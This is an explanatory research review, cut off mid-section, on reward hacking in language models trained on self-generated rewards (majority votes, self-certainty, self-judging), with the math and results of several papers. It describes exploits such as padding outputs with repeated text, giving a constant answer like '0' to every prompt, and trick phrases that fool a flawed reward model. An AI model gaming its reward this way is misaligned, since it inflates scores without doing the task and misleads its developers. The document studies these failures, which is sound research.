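# Reward hacking in language models trained on rewards they generate themselves

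## How a model can be trained on rewards it produces itself

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability at each position to every token in its vocabulary. Pre-training sets these probabilities by training the network to predict existing text. Developers then often add reinforcement learning, in which the model answers a set of prompts, a rule gives each answer a numerical reward, and an update to the network's parameters makes answers with high rewards more probable. This method has worked best in mathematics and programming, where a program can compare an answer with a known solution or run code against tests.

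Known solutions cost money, and for many tasks nobody has them. Several research groups have therefore computed the reward from the model's own outputs, for instance from how often its answers agree or how confident it is in them. Their first results were surprisingly good, sometimes close to those from training on known solutions. But because such a reward isn't independently checked against correct answers, a model might learn to raise it without getting better at the task. Researchers call this reward hacking and disagree about how vulnerable self-generated rewards are to it.

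### One training step

The model under training is the policy, a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. A rollout is one complete response sampled from it. Many experiments on self-generated rewards use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The trainer draws a batch of prompts, samples several rollouts for each, and scores them all. It then subtracts the average score for a prompt's rollouts from each of their scores. The result is the rollout's advantage, which is positive if the rollout scored above the average and negative if it scored below.

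Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, write the step for rollout $j$ on prompt $i$ as

$$A_{ij} = \frac{r_{ij}-\bar r_i}{s_i}, \qquad G=\sum_i\sum_j A_{ij}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{ij}\mid x_i).$$

Here $r_{ij}$ is the reward, $\bar r_i$ is the group average, and $s_i$ is either the standard deviation of the group's rewards or 1. The gradient term is the direction in parameter space that makes rollout $y_{ij}$ more probable. The update $G$ adds up these directions, each weighted by the rollout's advantage. Many implementations also subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

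Suppose the policy produces 8 rollouts for one prompt. Five end in the same wrong answer, two in the right answer, and one in some other wrong answer. A majority-vote reward gives 1 to every rollout whose final answer is the most frequent in the group and 0 to the rest, so the group average is 5/8. A gold reward, computed from the known correct answer, has an average of 2/8. With $s_i = 1$ the advantages are:

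| Rollouts | Vote reward | Advantage under the vote | Gold reward | Advantage under gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 with the shared wrong answer | 1 | +0.375 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 2 with the right answer | 0 | −0.625 | 1 | +0.75 |
| 1 with another wrong answer | 0 | −0.625 | 0 | −0.25 |

The two rewards push in the same direction only on the last row. Dividing by the standard deviation (0.48 for the vote, 0.43 for gold) changes the size of each value but not its sign, so the right answers get −1.29 under the vote and +1.73 under gold.

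Dividing by the standard deviation matters when a group is nearly unanimous. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, it gives more weight to questions whose scores vary little. If 7 of 8 rollouts agree, majority voting gives the eighth an advantage of −2.65, whether or not it is right. If all 8 agree, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. With gold rewards, this happens when the rollouts are all right or all wrong. In a batch of 256 prompts given to Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, Wilson and colleagues found only 164 with a mixture of right and wrong rollouts. On the others, majority voting often still produced an update.

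### Where the reward can come from

Gold rewards include program checks as well as reference answers. In *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe the usual forms as fixed rules that check whether a mathematics answer matches a known solution or whether code passes unit tests.

A learned reward model is a separate network trained on preference or correctness data to score responses. With preference data, developers commonly minimise the Bradley–Terry loss, $-\log \sigma(R(p,\tau^+) - R(p,\tau^-))$, where $R$ is the model's score, $\tau^+$ is the response that annotators preferred for prompt $p$, $\tau^-$ is the one they rejected, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The loss constrains only the difference between the two scores. A learned reward model is useful because it can grade questions that have no reference answer, but its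 scores are estimates. Liu and colleagues report that many reward models still generalise poorly to unfamiliar subjects, difficulty levels and formats.

The majority vote needs neither labels nor a second network. Writing $a(y)$ for the final answer in rollout $y$, and $n$ for the number of rollouts, the reward is

$$r(y_j) = \mathbf{1}\Big[a(y_j) = \arg\max_{a'} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[a(y_k)=a']\Big].$$

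Strictly this is a plurality rule, since the winning answer need not reach half the votes.

In *TTRL*, short for test-time reinforcement learning, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used majority voting to train a model on the same questions they would later test it on, without the correct answers. For each question, they sampled 64 rollouts, extracted the final answers, and took the most frequent as a provisional label. They then used 32 of the rollouts for a GRPO update. Each vote uses rollouts from the current policy, so the labels change as the policy does. Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 school and competition problems. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. Surprisingly, the trained model's average accuracy on single answers exceeded the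 accuracy of the original model's majority vote, which might have been expected to be the upper limit.

Zuo and colleagues attribute part of this to what they call a "lucky hit", in which the voted label is wrong but a rollout with a different wrong answer still correctly gets a reward of zero. On AIME 2024 the vote initially picked the right label for only 37% of questions, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct because the wrong answers were scattered. In the worked example above, the wrong answers bunch together, and only one reward in eight is correct. The 92% is also less impressive than it looks, because for a model that is right about 13% of the time, a rule that gave every rollout zero would be correct on roughly 87% of them and would teach the model nothing.

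In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) use the same reward on ordinary training sets instead of test questions, and call the method Self-Rewarded Training. They sample 32 rollouts per prompt, take the vote among those with a readable answer, and update the model on all 32.

A certainty reward ignores agreement and reads the policy's own token probabilities. The best-known version is self-certainty, which Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Without External Rewards*, put in place of the gold reward in GRPO. For an output $o$ to a question $q$, with vocabulary $\mathcal V$,

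$$\text{Self-certainty}(o\mid q) = -\frac{1}{|o|\,|\mathcal V|}\sum_{i=1}^{|o|}\sum_{j=1}^{|\mathcal V|}\log\big(|\mathcal V|\; p_\theta(j\mid q,o_{<i})\big).$$

At each position, the formula measures how far the next-token distribution is from uniform, then averages these values over the output. With a toy vocabulary of four tokens, equal probabilities score 0, and a distribution of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% scores about 2.1. The reward depends on confidence throughout the output rather than only in the final answer, so it also works for text with no extractable answer. Because the scores are continuous, rollouts in a group almost never tie, and dividing by the standard deviation turns even tiny differences in confidence into advantages of ordinary size.

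*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) lists several measures related to self-certainty, including negative entropy (entropy is the spread of the next-token distribution) and the probability of the whole output. It classes both certainty and voting as intrinsic rewards because they come from the model alone.

In self-judging, the model scores an answer without a reference to compare it with. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang et al., 2024) compares three ways of doing this: taking the probability the model gives to the word "Correct", having it write a score after some reasoning (either 1 to 10 or yes/no), and running a knockout tournament between pairs of answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) uses as its reward the log-probability that an evaluator, which can be the policy itself, gives to "Yes" when assessing a solution. He et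 al. class self-verification as an external reward because checking an answer can be a different and easier computation from finding it. However, the judgment still comes from the same network, so experiments need to establish whether it is independent of that network's mistakes.

All three self-generated rewards allow label-free training, where the model is given prompts but no answers. In data-free training, the model also writes the prompts, usually with one copy proposing problems and another solving them.

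### Reward hacking in learned reward models

Reward hacking occurs when the training reward rises while the quality it is meant to measure stays flat or falls. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines the related term overoptimisation more narrowly, as a regime in which more proxy reward means strictly less true reward. The wider definition also includes runs in which quality has stopped improving but the reward is still rising.

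The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements are too expensive to collect at every stage of training, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They treated its scores as correct and called them "gold", although there was no answer key. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, which they used to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. When they then optimised a policy against a proxy, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose to a peak and then fell.

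They measured how far the policy had moved by $d$, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained and the initial policy. For reinforcement learning the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d),$$

with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depending on the proxy. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, so a proxy with a smaller $\beta$ tolerates more optimisation before the true score turns down. Larger proxies and more preference data gave better gold scores. Increasing the size of the policy hardly changed the point at which the gold score peaked. A penalty on KL divergence acted much like stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

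One of their arguments applies directly to self-generated rewards. If a proxy equals the true reward plus independent, well-behaved noise, selecting for a high proxy score partly selects for noise. The expected true reward still rises, but more slowly, by the factor $\mathrm{Var}(X)/(\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z))$, where $X$ is the true reward and $Z$ the noise. For the true reward to fall, the errors must be worse than this, such as extreme errors or errors that optimisation can find. A reward's error rate alone is therefore a poor guide to how exploitable it is.

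Learned reward models are still vulnerable to reward hacking. *HARVE* (2026) reports testing eight open models on pairs that each contained a sound response and one designed to exploit the scorer. The models preferred the sound response in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs on average, but one model did so in only 21% of pairs for one type of attack. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* cites earlier work that found the same rise and fall in methods that optimise a policy directly on preference data, without a separate reward model.

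### Why a model might be able to supervise itself

The case for self-supervision rests on the idea that checking an answer can be easier than producing one. Song and colleagues turn this into a measurable quantity, the generation–verification gap. Let $J(f)$ be the average quality of the answers of model $f$. Have the model score its own answers, reweight its output distribution in favour of those it scores highly, and call the result $f[w(\hat u_f)]$, where $\hat u_f$ is the model's score and $w$ turns scores into weights. The gap is

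$$\mathrm{gap}(f) = J\big(f[w(\hat u_f)]\big) - J(f).$$

If a model answers correctly 30% of the time and, when judging its own answers, accepts 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones, then 46% of the accepted answers are right. That is 16 points higher than for all its answers. If it accepted 80% of both, there would be no difference, no matter how confident its verdicts sounded.

The definition also covers voting, where the score is agreement. The gap is then the accuracy of the most common answer minus the accuracy of a single rollout. For the prompt with 8 rollouts above, the gap is −25 points, because the most common answer is wrong while 25% of the rollouts are right. Training on votes relies on there being fewer prompts like this one than prompts where the most common answer is right.

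Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish three gaps between recognising a good answer and producing one, which the literature tends to conflate. The computational gap occurs in problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. The aesthetic gap is the ability to recognise good writing without being able to produce it. The factual gap is the difference between recognising a fact and recalling it. They studied the factual gap by training eight open models on invented facts, and found that the models consistently learned to verify a fact before they could generate it. After training on a rewritten version of a fact, the models produced the new answer but still accepted the old one, so a judge in that state would reward either answer.

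The evidence for reasoning tasks is mixed. In Song and colleagues' tests on two mathematics benchmarks, the smallest models had no positive gap under almost any verification method, even when they could solve a fair number of the problems. With written-out scoring, the gap relative to the available room for improvement grew with pre-training compute. The gap disappeared within a few rounds of self-improvement. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) likewise finds that small models often turn correct solutions into incorrect ones when they act on their own feedback, while models with at least 12 billion parameters come closer to the results of true supervision.

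The gap also may not exist in general. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) cites work suggesting that models are often no better at telling their own good answers from bad than at producing good answers. It also describes how a model may correct an error that a user shows it but miss the identical error in its own output. According to *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), training a model to produce better solutions does not make it better at checking them, although training it to check does improve its solutions. If this holds widely, a model's answers could improve during training beyond its ability to judge them.

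### The claim that self-generated rewards resist exploitation

Zuo and colleagues remark in passing, while discussing related work, that a majority-vote reward comes from the model itself and "mitigates reward hacking". It may do so because it avoids a weakness of frozen reward models, which have fixed errors that a policy can find over thousands of updates. A vote also compares only final answers, so length, flattery or a confident tone earn no reward unless they change the answer. But the policy supplies both the answer and the standard for judging it, and Shafayat and colleagues warn that it can raise its reward by becoming more consistent without becoming more correct. The argument about tone does not apply to self-judging, because a judge reads the whole response. Voting, certainty and self-judging need separate tests for reward hacking.

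The strongest evidence for self-generated rewards would come from matched runs that share a starting policy, prompts and number of updates, with some trained on a self-generated reward and others on a learned reward model. Gold accuracy on unseen questions would keep rising under the self-generated reward after it had started to fall under the learned reward model. Evidence against self-generated rewards would include a reward that rises while hidden gold accuracy stalls or drops, a judge that accepts a growing share of wrong answers, and a late collapse in which accuracy falls sharply and outputs become degenerate.

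Early gains are weak evidence that a reward will hold up, because the gold score in Gao and colleagues' experiments also rose at first. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments on a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, accuracy on MATH500 rose from 54.4% to 63.6% with gold rewards, 63.6% with votes and 61.2% with self-certainty. One cannot tell from these figures alone which reward would fail under longer training. Larger reward models trained on more data hold up better, so outperforming a weak one proves little. Gao and colleagues also caution against using KL divergence to compare optimisation methods, because different methods can move a policy very different distances for the same gain in reward.

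## What behaviour each reward favours in theory

Whether a model learns to exploit a reward depends on which policies score highest under it and which of these training can reach from the starting model. The theory of self-generated rewards covers majority voting best and certainty rewards less well. For self-judging, the known bounds depend on the judge's error rate, which only audits can establish.

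### How voting sharpens a policy

He and colleagues start from the usual training objective, which is the expected reward minus a penalty of weight $\beta$ on the KL divergence from a reference policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb E_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

At the optimum, the quantity $r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ must be the same for every response. If it were higher for one response than for another, moving a little probability to the first would raise the objective. Solving for $\pi$ gives

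$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

A majority-vote reward is either 1 or 0. The formula therefore multiplies the probability of every response that ends in the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, leaves the other responses alone, and rescales the total. If the majority answer had probability $p$ before, it now has

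$$p^*=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}.$$

The odds $p/(1-p)$ grow by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta=1$ the factor is 2.72, so a majority answer that starts at a probability of 0.40 rises to 0.64.

Next, He and colleagues repeat the step, each time using the current policy as the new reference. The probability of the majority answer rises from 0.64 to 0.83, then to 0.93 and 0.97. With each repetition, the total probability of all other answers shrinks by a factor that approaches $e^{-1/\beta}$, here 0.37. The policy therefore converges on the initial majority answer, whether or not that answer is correct. Responses that reach the majority answer keep the same relative probabilities as in the starting model.

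Real training takes one gradient step towards the optimum after each vote instead of jumping straight to it. He and colleagues write this step as $p_{k+1}=p_k+\eta_k(p^*_{k+1}-p_k)$, with $\eta_k$ between 0 and 1. If $\eta_k$ is 0.1, the first step in the example goes only from 0.40 to 0.42, but $p_k$ still moves towards the same final value.

This result depends on renewing the reference. Many implementations penalise distance from the starting model throughout, and with $\beta=1$ the majority answer's probability would then stop at 0.64 however long training lasted. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan (2025), in *Certified Self-Consistency*, derive the same formula with a fixed reference, so their result is a single shift towards the majority answer. They also prove that a smaller $\beta$ makes the model's most probable answer stand out more clearly from the runner-up, so fewer rollouts are needed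 to identify it, whether or not it is correct.

In practice, a fixed reference offers little protection because the KL penalty is small or absent. Shafayat and colleagues use a coefficient of 0.001, and He and colleagues use no KL penalty by default. A $\beta$ of at least 0.38 would be needed, by the formula above, to keep an answer that starts with a probability of 40% below 90%.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, reach the same conclusion under different assumptions. They treat the KL penalty as negligible and training as a continuous flow along the gradient. Their proposition on model collapse is that the probability of the policy's most likely answer converges to 1, and that reward hacking follows if that answer is wrong. On such a prompt, the vote reward approaches its maximum while accuracy goes to zero.

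### What the convergence proof assumes

He and colleagues make two assumptions. Majority stability means that the same answer wins every vote. Effective learning means that every update raises that answer's probability. Their proof uses a slightly stronger version of effective learning, in which $\eta_k$ never falls below some fixed positive value. Without this bound, the probability could rise by ever smaller amounts and level off well short of 1.

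They tested both assumptions on four problems from MATH-500, training on one problem at a time and taking each vote over 1,024 rollouts. At the first step, the winning answer to each problem had 7% to 15% of the rollouts. After 50 steps, the same answer had 98.5% to 99.8%.

This supports the theorem well under those conditions, but ordinary training uses far fewer rollouts. He and colleagues normally use 8 and consider that reasonably stable, which seems optimistic for problems like these four. An answer with a probability of 7% appears about once in every two groups of 8, so the winner of any one vote would depend largely on luck.

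Even with two possible answers, a vote among few rollouts is unreliable. If one answer has a probability of 55% and the other 45%, the less likely answer wins outright in 26% of votes among 8 rollouts and ties in another 26%. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan bound the chance that a vote doesn't pick the most likely answer by $(k-1)e^{-n\delta^2/2}$, where $k$ is the number of possible answers, $n$ the number of rollouts and $\delta$ the gap between the top two probabilities. In the 55–45 case, the bound is 0.96 with 8 rollouts and 0.006 with 1,024, so it guarantees almost nothing for the smaller vote.

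A few votes with the wrong winner may not matter, because later votes can undo their effect. But a run of them could make the second most likely answer the most likely one, and voting would then sharpen the policy towards that answer. This possibility follows from the update rule, but none of these theorems covers it.

### One answer to every prompt

Shafayat and colleagues make a simpler argument that leaves out the starting model. Since the vote rewards only consistency, a policy that gives the same response to every prompt earns the maximum reward. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "0" to every mathematics problem.

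The argument is correct, but the policy it describes is only one of many optimal policies. Any policy that always gives the same answer to the same prompt earns a reward of 1. For 30 questions whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, there are $10^{90}$ ways to assign one answer to each question, and all of them earn the full vote reward. Of these, 1,000 give the same answer to every question, and one is completely correct. Shafayat and colleagues expect training to end in the constant answer when that is easier to learn than the task. This is plausible, since a constant answer doesn't require reading the question, but it is a conjecture about how networks learn.

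The sharpening theorem gives a different result. Under majority stability, each prompt keeps its initial majority answer, so the policy can end up giving the same answer to every prompt only if that answer was already the majority answer on every prompt. Accuracy on the training prompts converges to the accuracy of the initial model's majority vote.

Suppose the right answer is the model's most likely answer on 60 of 100 prompts, with a probability of 50%. On the other 40, a wrong answer is most likely and the right one has a probability of 10%. A single rollout is then right 34% of the time. Sharpening the policy until it always gives its most likely answer raises accuracy to 60%. A policy that always answers "0" would be right only on the prompts whose answer is 0.

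If the initial majority vote is at least as accurate as a single rollout, sharpening alone could not push this model below 34% on its training prompts, although this conclusion does not appear in any of these papers. Accuracy could fall below 34% only if the majority answer changed from right to wrong on some prompts, which would mean that majority stability had failed. The initial vote is usually at least as accurate as a single rollout, but not always. If every prompt had a wrong answer at 40% and the right one at 30%, sharpening would take accuracy from 30% to zero without changing any majority answer.

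The inference also does not extend to new questions. In one extreme test, He and colleagues sampled 8 rollouts for each of 1,024 prompts, computed the majority votes once, and made 1,024 updates with those fixed rewards. The vote reward reached 1.0, while accuracy on three held-out competition sets fell to zero. They present this as confirmation that training can reach the theoretical optimum, but the theorem does not predict the loss of accuracy on other questions. Ordinary training may be less destructive, because all the rollouts in this test came from the model before training and became more outdated as the updates continued.

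A KL penalty can in principle separate a policy that always gives the majority answer from one that always answers "0", even when both earn a reward of 1. Moving all probability onto responses that originally had a total probability of $p$ produces a divergence of $-\ln p$. This is 0.92 for a majority answer with an original probability of 0.40, and 6.9 for a "0" that the model gave once in a thousand rollouts. With a penalty coefficient of $\beta=1$, the reward minus the penalty is 0.08 for the majority answer and −5.9 for "0". With $\beta=0.001$, the values are 0.999 and 0.993, so the penalty barely distinguishes the two policies.

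### Short outputs and repeated text

To extend the sharpening result to certainty rewards, He and colleagues write most self-generated rewards as a cross-entropy, a measure of mismatch, between the model's distribution and a fixed or sharpened target. For the rewards that measure closeness to a sharp target, they sketch a proof that relies on more probable responses always earning higher rewards, a property they call reward–confidence monotonicity. They acknowledge that self-certainty lacks this property, because it measures distance from a uniform distribution, and needs a separate analysis. They have therefore proved their general claim, that all such rewards sharpen the initial distribution, only for voting, and they argue for it informally for the other rewards.

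The property also fails for some rewards that the sketch is meant to cover. Consider the average log-probability per token, which He and colleagues call trajectory-level entropy. A response of 10 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, has a total probability of about 1 in 1,000. For a response of 100 tokens at 0.9 each, the total is about 1 in 38,000. The longer response is much less probable but earns the higher reward, −0.11 against −0.69, so rewarding confidence per token can favour a less probable response when lengths differ.

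The simplest certainty reward is the probability of the whole output, which is the product of its token probabilities. Every extra token multiplies the product by a number below 1. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token output gets a reward of 0.35 and a 100-token output gets 0.00003. A policy can therefore raise its reward by stating an answer without reasoning, whether or not the answer is right. He et al. attribute the shrinking outputs they observed with this reward to this incentive.

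Averaging over tokens removes the penalty on length but creates an incentive to repeat. After a phrase has occurred several times, the next token is nearly certain, so each further repetition adds tokens with almost no entropy. If 100 tokens of reasoning have an average entropy of 0.5, appending 300 tokens of repeated text at 0.01 lowers the average to 0.13. A reward of negative average entropy therefore rises, although the reasoning and the answer are unchanged.

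He et al. suggest that normalising for length, for instance by using the average log-probability, would probably reduce the bias towards brevity. However, this average has the same formula as their trajectory-level reward, which they list among the rewards that lead to repetition, so using it would replace one exploit with another.

Self-certainty is also an average over tokens, so padding with highly predictable text should raise it. It has no maximum, whereas a vote reward cannot exceed 1. In the earlier four-token example, cutting the three 1% probabilities to 0.01% each raises the score from 2.1 to 5.5, even though the model's choice of token hardly changes. The score keeps growing as those probabilities approach zero. He et al. consider self-certainty less aggressive than rewarding probability directly. The formula alone is not enough to determine how fast a policy would exploit self-certainty.

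Both exploits come from scoring individual tokens. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan instead propose a certainty reward for low entropy in the distribution of final answers across a group of rollouts. For $\beta$ above 1, the best policy raises each answer's original probability to the power $\beta/(\beta-1)$ and rescales. The reasoning that leads to a given answer keeps its original distribution, so the reward does not directly favour brevity or repetition. Like a vote, it still favours the answer that was most common at the start.

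### When a trick answer first pays

The strongest argument for voting over a learned reward model concerns how an exploit begins. None of these papers compares the two on this point, so this comparison is an inference from the reward formulas.

A learned reward model scores each response separately. Suppose it has a flaw, such as always giving a high score to responses that contain a certain phrase. The first rollout that contains the phrase gets a high score immediately, whatever the other rollouts contain. If one of 16 rollouts scores 1 and the rest score 0, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives that rollout an advantage of +3.87, and the update makes the phrase more likely.

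When the reward comes from a vote, a trick answer that appears in only one rollout gets a reward of zero. If 10 of the 16 rollouts share another answer, the trick answer has an advantage of −1.29, and the update makes it less likely. It gets a positive reward only when it is the most frequent answer in its group. That requires several rollouts to make the same mistake at once, which is unlikely while the mistake is rare.

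An exploit needs far fewer votes to win on hard prompts. When the other answers are scattered and none appears more than twice, 3 of 16 rollouts are enough, and each of the three gets an advantage of +2.08. The table compares how often the two kinds of exploit would be rewarded in a group of 16, assuming independent rollouts and no rival answer with more than two votes.

| Chance that a rollout contains the trick | Groups with at least 1 such rollout (enough for a flawed reward model) | Groups with at least 3 (enough for a vote) |
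|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 0.05% |
| 3% | 39% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 81% | 21% |
| 20% | 97% | 65% |

At 1%, the vote is about 300 times less likely to reward the trick, but at 20% most of that protection is gone. Prompts with a strong majority stay safe for longer because the trick must overtake that majority. A stock answer is therefore likely to win first on questions the model cannot solve, where the other answers are most scattered.

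The barrier also works against rare correct answers, because a vote penalises them just as it penalises rare tricks. If the model solves a hard problem in only one rollout of 16, a gold reward gives that rollout an advantage of +3.87, while a vote for another answer gives it a negative advantage.

Certainty and self-judging rewards are closer to a learned reward model than to a vote, because a single response can exploit them without other responses agreeing with it. A certainty reward depends only on the token probabilities of one rollout, so padding a response with repeated text raises its reward immediately. The same is true of a response that happens to persuade a judge. Unlike a learned reward model's scores, however, these scores change as the policy changes.

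Any kind of exploit that is almost absent from the starting model needs time to become common, even if the reward always favours it. In the simplified setting of Zhang and colleagues, where rewards lie between 0 and 1, the probability of any response can grow by at most a factor of $e^{2T}$ after training time $T$. Their analysis does not include division by the standard deviation, which gives a lone success in a large group an unusually big advantage.

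### When all the rollouts agree

When every rollout for a prompt gives the same answer, every advantage is zero and the vote stops changing the policy on that prompt. A learned reward model or a certainty reward can still score one phrasing higher than another when the answers are identical. Stopping at this point is a benefit of voting if the policy has settled on the right answer.

If the policy settles on a wrong answer to a prompt, the vote can't correct it, because the advantage is zero when every rollout gives the same answer. If one rollout later produces the right answer while the others repeat the wrong one, the vote rewards the wrong answer and penalises the right one. If the policy has settled on one answer to every prompt, the whole batch has zero advantage and the vote provides no update.

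Once all the rollouts for a prompt agree, the vote itself gives the policy no push to change its answer, but other parts of training could still change it. A KL penalty towards the starting model pulls the policy back towards its earlier variety of answers, though only weakly if the coefficient is 0.001. Updates on prompts where the rollouts still disagree may also change the answers to other prompts.

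### What the theory leaves out by treating prompts separately

These derivations cover one prompt at a time. Zhang and colleagues make this simplification explicit by assuming a tabular policy, which has a separate adjustable number for each possible output and in which an update on one prompt does not affect the others. A real language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so learning to answer "0" on one problem may make "0" more likely on the next.

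This omission matters most for the constant answer. A tabular policy would have to learn "0" separately for each prompt, against whatever majority that prompt already had, so there would be no reason for all the prompts to end with the same answer. In a shared network, a stock answer that wins the vote on a few hard prompts could become more likely on other prompts too, until it wins on easier ones. This is a plausible way that majority stability might fail across a dataset, but the theorems neither prove it nor rule it out, and they don't show how many updates it would take.

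Shared parameters can also help. Like Zuo and colleagues, Cordero-Encinar and Duncan found that training on votes can make a model's single answers more accurate than the initial model's vote. On MATH-500, a vote among 100 rollouts of Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right 62.2% of the time before this training, and single answers were right 83.6% of the time after it. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the figures were 36.6% and 71.9%.

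If training had only sharpened each prompt's answers towards the initial majority, accuracy would have stopped near the level of the initial vote. It rose further, so the majority answer must have changed from wrong to right on many questions. Part of the gain may come from the model learning to put its answers in a form that the grading program can read, which would also change the count. In either case, majority stability failed. A change of majority can therefore be an improvement or the start of a collapse, depending on how an update from one prompt affects the others.

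## Measurements of how wrong majority votes affect the training update

According to the sharpening theorem, training on majority votes moves the model's answers to each prompt towards the answer that was most common at the start. Wilson and colleagues begin with a result from Zuo and colleagues that the theorem does not explain. Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH-500 questions without labels, and the accuracy of a majority vote among 64 of its answers rose from 66.4% to 85.2%. The most common answer must therefore have changed from wrong to right on at least 94 of the 500 questions, even though the votes on those questions initially rewarded the wrong answer.

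Wilson and colleagues attribute this to what the model learns from other questions. A wrong vote pushes the shared parameters in a wrong direction, but wrong votes on different prompts largely cancel if they push in unrelated directions. The useful parts of the gradients point the same way and add up. On this account, error coherence (the degree to which errors on different prompts push in the same direction) matters more than the number of wrong votes.

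### Comparing two rewards on the same responses

To test the idea, Wilson and colleagues needed to know the update each reward would produce from the same responses. For every response, they computed the gradient of its log-probability, which has one entry per model parameter. They compressed this gradient to 65,536 numbers with a count sketch, which assigns each entry to a random bin, randomly keeps or flips its sign, and adds up the entries in each bin. This roughly preserves the angles between gradients. Cosines between sketches were within 0.004 of the exact values, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle and −1 the opposite direction.

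Replacing gold rewards with votes or any other reward changes only the advantages that weight these gradients and requires no new rollouts. The main comparisons use only prompts with both right and wrong rollouts.

The cosine between a vote update and a gold update is hard to interpret alone, because most of the gradient from any prompt is specific to that prompt. Even two gold updates from different prompts are far from parallel. Wilson and colleagues therefore split the prompts at random into halves $\mathcal A$ and $\mathcal B$ and computed

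$$X=\cos(G_{\text{vote}}^{\mathcal A},G_{\text{gold}}^{\mathcal B}),\quad Y=\cos(G_{\text{gold}}^{\mathcal A},G_{\text{gold}}^{\mathcal B}),\quad Z=\cos(G_{\text{vote}}^{\mathcal A},G_{\text{vote}}^{\mathcal B}).$$

$Y$ gives the agreement of gold with itself, and $X$ can be compared with it. They then combined the three into a noise-corrected cosine,

$$c_\infty=\frac{X}{\sqrt{YZ}}.$$

The update from each half is an average update plus noise from the choice of prompts. The noise in one half is independent of the noise in the other, so on average it doesn't change the inner product of the two updates. But it makes both updates longer, which lowers all three cosines. Dividing by $\sqrt{YZ}$ cancels this effect and estimates the cosine that an unlimited supply of prompts would give. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, this gives $0.834/\sqrt{0.842\times0.831}$, or just under 1.

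| Model | Gold against gold | Vote against gold | Noise-corrected cosine (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 (0.988 to 1.006) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 (0.965 to 1.043) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 (0.968 to 1.021) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 (0.921 to 1.072) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 (0.940 to 1.073) |

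A true cosine cannot exceed 1, but sampling error can push an estimate above 1. All five intervals include 1, so on every model the average vote update may point in exactly the same direction as the average gold update. But only the estimate for Qwen3-1.7B-Base is precise. The interval for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct extends down to 0.940, which corresponds to an angle of about 20 degrees between the two updates.

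Leaving out the prompts where gold gives no gradient also makes the vote look somewhat better than it is. For Qwen3-4B-Base, adding those prompts back barely changed the noise-corrected cosine (0.985), but it made the vote update larger and increased its angle to the gold update in that batch from about 22 to 28 degrees.

### Why unrelated errors cancel

The vote update can differ from the gold update in two ways, which Wilson and colleagues separate by writing

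$$G_{\text{vote}}=(1-\lambda)\,G_{\text{gold}}+E_\perp,$$

where $E_\perp$ is at right angles to $G_{\text{gold}}$. The shrinkage $\lambda$ is the share of the gold update that the vote fails to deliver. The misdirection is the relative size of the sideways part, $R_\perp=\lVert E_\perp\rVert/\lVert G_{\text{gold}}\rVert$. Shrinkage acts much like a lower learning rate, and only misdirection changes where the model goes. The cosine between the two updates is $(1-\lambda)/\sqrt{(1-\lambda)^2+R_\perp^2}$.

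Misdirection depends on how vectors add up. The squared length of a sum of vectors equals the sum of their squared lengths plus twice the inner product of each pair. The length of a sum of $B$ vectors grows only as $\sqrt B$ if the inner products average out to zero, as in a random walk, but eventually grows in proportion to $B$ if the vectors share a common component.

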